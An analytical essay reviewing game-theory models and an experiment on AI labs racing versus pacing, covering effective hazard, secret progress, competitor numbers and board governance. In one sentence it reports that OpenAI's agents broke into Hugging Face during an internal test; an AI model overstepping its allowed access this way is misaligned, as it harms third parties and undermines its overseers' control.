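Real labs can restart after a pause, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) allows for this. In its model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is above that threshold, so firms can stay safe by developing at speed g, which the paper calls pacing.

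The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race past the safety threshold. Let α be how much a firm's own progress raises its profit and β how much its rival's progress lowers it:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race, and lasting cooperation between level firms is impossible.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, the firms may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
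- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

In one example α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so either outcome is possible. If the leader expects its rival to race whatever happens, pacing until the rival catches up and then racing gives it a payoff of 0.3396, against 0.3448 for racing from the start. The slowdown would reduce its payoff by only about 1.5%, but a firm that maximises profit would still race from the start.

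In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, and only then do both firms slow down together. The leader therefore has to give up its whole lead to get cooperation. On this view, a rival that keeps training during another lab's pause may still be willing to slow down once it catches up, but until then it would behave the same way as a firm that meant to race forever.

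The model also covers progress that a firm keeps internal, which rivals see only when the firm deploys it, after a lag L. If one firm secretly develops at full speed while the other holds to a fraction g of that speed, the first builds a lead of L(1 − g) before the other notices. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release for about four months. With a lag of that length and g at one half, the faster firm would gain a lead worth two months of full-speed development.

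Pacing fails at a low effective hazard, however short the lag in detecting cheating, but can survive any lag at a high one. At intermediate hazards, in the simplest case, it survives only if the lag is short enough that a lab would gain less from a secret lead than it would lose from the end of cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let such evaluators in, and that promise could affect the pace of development even though it doesn't limit how fast any lab can move.

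This result seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that information can raise the risk. The findings differ because a team that learns it is level with another in a single decision can only respond by cutting safety, while a firm in a continuing race can use the information to reward restraint and retaliate against cheating.

The model makes hidden progress look safer than it is by assuming that an undeployed capability creates no danger and brings no profit. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and labs use unreleased models to speed up their own research. A real lab could therefore gain more from secrecy, and do more harm, than a lab in the model would.

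### More competitors, and a race nobody wants

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study how the number of firms affects the AGI race. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they find that as more firms enter, each devotes a larger share to speed, development gets faster and a harmful outcome becomes more likely.

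They are more optimistic than Gan about one firm's restraint. If a company can convince its competitors that it is committed to moving more cautiously, they should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. An announcement it could withdraw a month later would presumably have much less effect.

Firms may also keep racing when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This is another explanation for why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. They could sincerely prefer that nobody built it and still see no benefit in leaving the race.

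Whether splitting the industry into more labs speeds up development depends on the assumptions. Gan's baseline keeps total hazard the same however many labs there are, so each lab feels responsible for less of it as their number grows. If each lab instead carries a fixed amount of hazard, the incentive to pursue the prize is strongest with three labs and weakens beyond that. Each lab may then do less research, although total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which go up to five labs.

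### An experiment on falling behind

Models assume that people respond to incentives in particular ways, and small experiments can test those assumptions. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

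Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

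Only players who won or tied could suffer a "setback", which took away everything they had earned in the game. The risk rose with the fraction of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. One player's setback did not reduce the other's earnings.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They had also expected a participant's general attitude to risk to predict these choices, but it did not.

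The clearest of the other patterns was that people copied their opponents. The odds of an Unsafe choice were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. People were therefore more likely to play Safe after an opponent did, which is mildly encouraging for a lab that hopes others will match its restraint.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, participants who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. The difference was only just statistically significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in the other (p = 0.113). If participants had themselves chosen Unsafe and their opponents Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

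The game's rules also strongly reward a small amount of unsafe play. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60%, if one player always chooses Safe and the other chooses Unsafe just once, the second player wins the whole prize at a risk of under 7%, for an expected total of about 103 points. Playing Safe in every round would have led to a tie and earned that player 59 points. Real decisions about training runs rarely offer such a large gain for so little risk.

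Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their main findings came from exploratory analysis and do not establish cause and effect. The experiment took about 20 minutes, involved small sums and showed each player exactly what the other had done. It also left out the shared catastrophe that is central to most race models. It is reasonable evidence that people copy a visible competitor, but weak evidence of how a company would respond to a rival's private decision to delay a training run.

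### Where a mission or a board would enter the equations

All of these models treat a lab as one actor with one payoff. This simplification does little harm for some questions. If the chief executive, the investors and the staff all want speed, for example, it hardly matters whose payoff the model uses.

A model that gives a lab a single payoff works badly when the lab's directors, staff and investors disagree. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors, its staff and Microsoft wanted different things, and the outcome depended on who could make the others back down. Such a model can represent the company before or after that week, but not the dispute. It also cannot represent researchers who leave a lab because it moves too fast.

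A mission could change the payoff itself. In Gan's model, a lab in a level race accepts another month of delay if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least:

(r + κ(N − 1)π/N) ÷ w

Here w is how much of the hazard from its own research the lab counts. With three labs, a lab that cares only about its own losses has a w of one third, which gives the racing figure of 0.0825. If it also cares about the other two labs' losses, w is 1 and the figure falls to 0.0275. When all three labs count each other's losses, Gan finds that research drops from 50% to 3.1% of computing power and the risk drops from 75% to 33%. Counting harm to the public would raise w further. Fudenberg and Koh likewise note that firms would find it easier to pace if they took any of society's losses into account.

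Changing w at only one lab would have a much smaller effect, because its rivals' payoffs would stay the same. In Gan's restraint table, even a lab that almost stops achieves only 27% of what a common rule would.

It would also be hard to tell from a lab's behaviour whether its mission was responsible for its restraint. Doubling w, the weight the lab gives to other people's losses, has the same effect on this calculation as doubling its estimate of the danger. If Anthropic delays a run and Meta does not, Anthropic may care more about other people's losses, or its leaders may believe that the risk is higher. Only the first explanation would be evidence that the mission had changed what the company wanted.

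Ownership could affect a lab's restraint by changing the prize its decision-makers stand to win. A lab whose decision-makers gained nothing from commercial leadership would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.0075, less than a tenth of the racing figure. Anthropic's trustees come close to this because they have no financial stake, but they don't decide when to train. The founders do have a stake, and so does the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's old profit cap was too high to change the calculation much.

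A board with the power to halt training can matter even if managers' payoffs stay the same, because it can put a ceiling on x, as Gan's restrained lab does to itself. The ceiling has an effect only if it is below the share managers would have chosen. It must also apply to research, since blocking only releases leaves x unchanged. Finally, it has to last, because rivals who expect a reversal have no reason to respond. Staff and investors reversed the OpenAI board's decision within five days, and rivals may expect that to happen again.

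Governance could also affect what rivals believe. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm is more willing to stop if it believes its competitor would also stop under some conditions. An independent body that could force a lab to halt might give rivals that confidence, if they could see that its power was real. Competitors can't check this at Anthropic, because the company keeps the agreement governing its Long-Term Benefit Trust private.

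Small differences in what a lab wants would matter most where the choice is already close. In the example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the leader refused to slow down over a loss of about 1.5%. A board that put even a modest value on safety would accept that loss. But the rival was going to race regardless, so the board would have given up its lead for a short period of safety. The gain would last only if the rival was willing to slow down once it had caught up.
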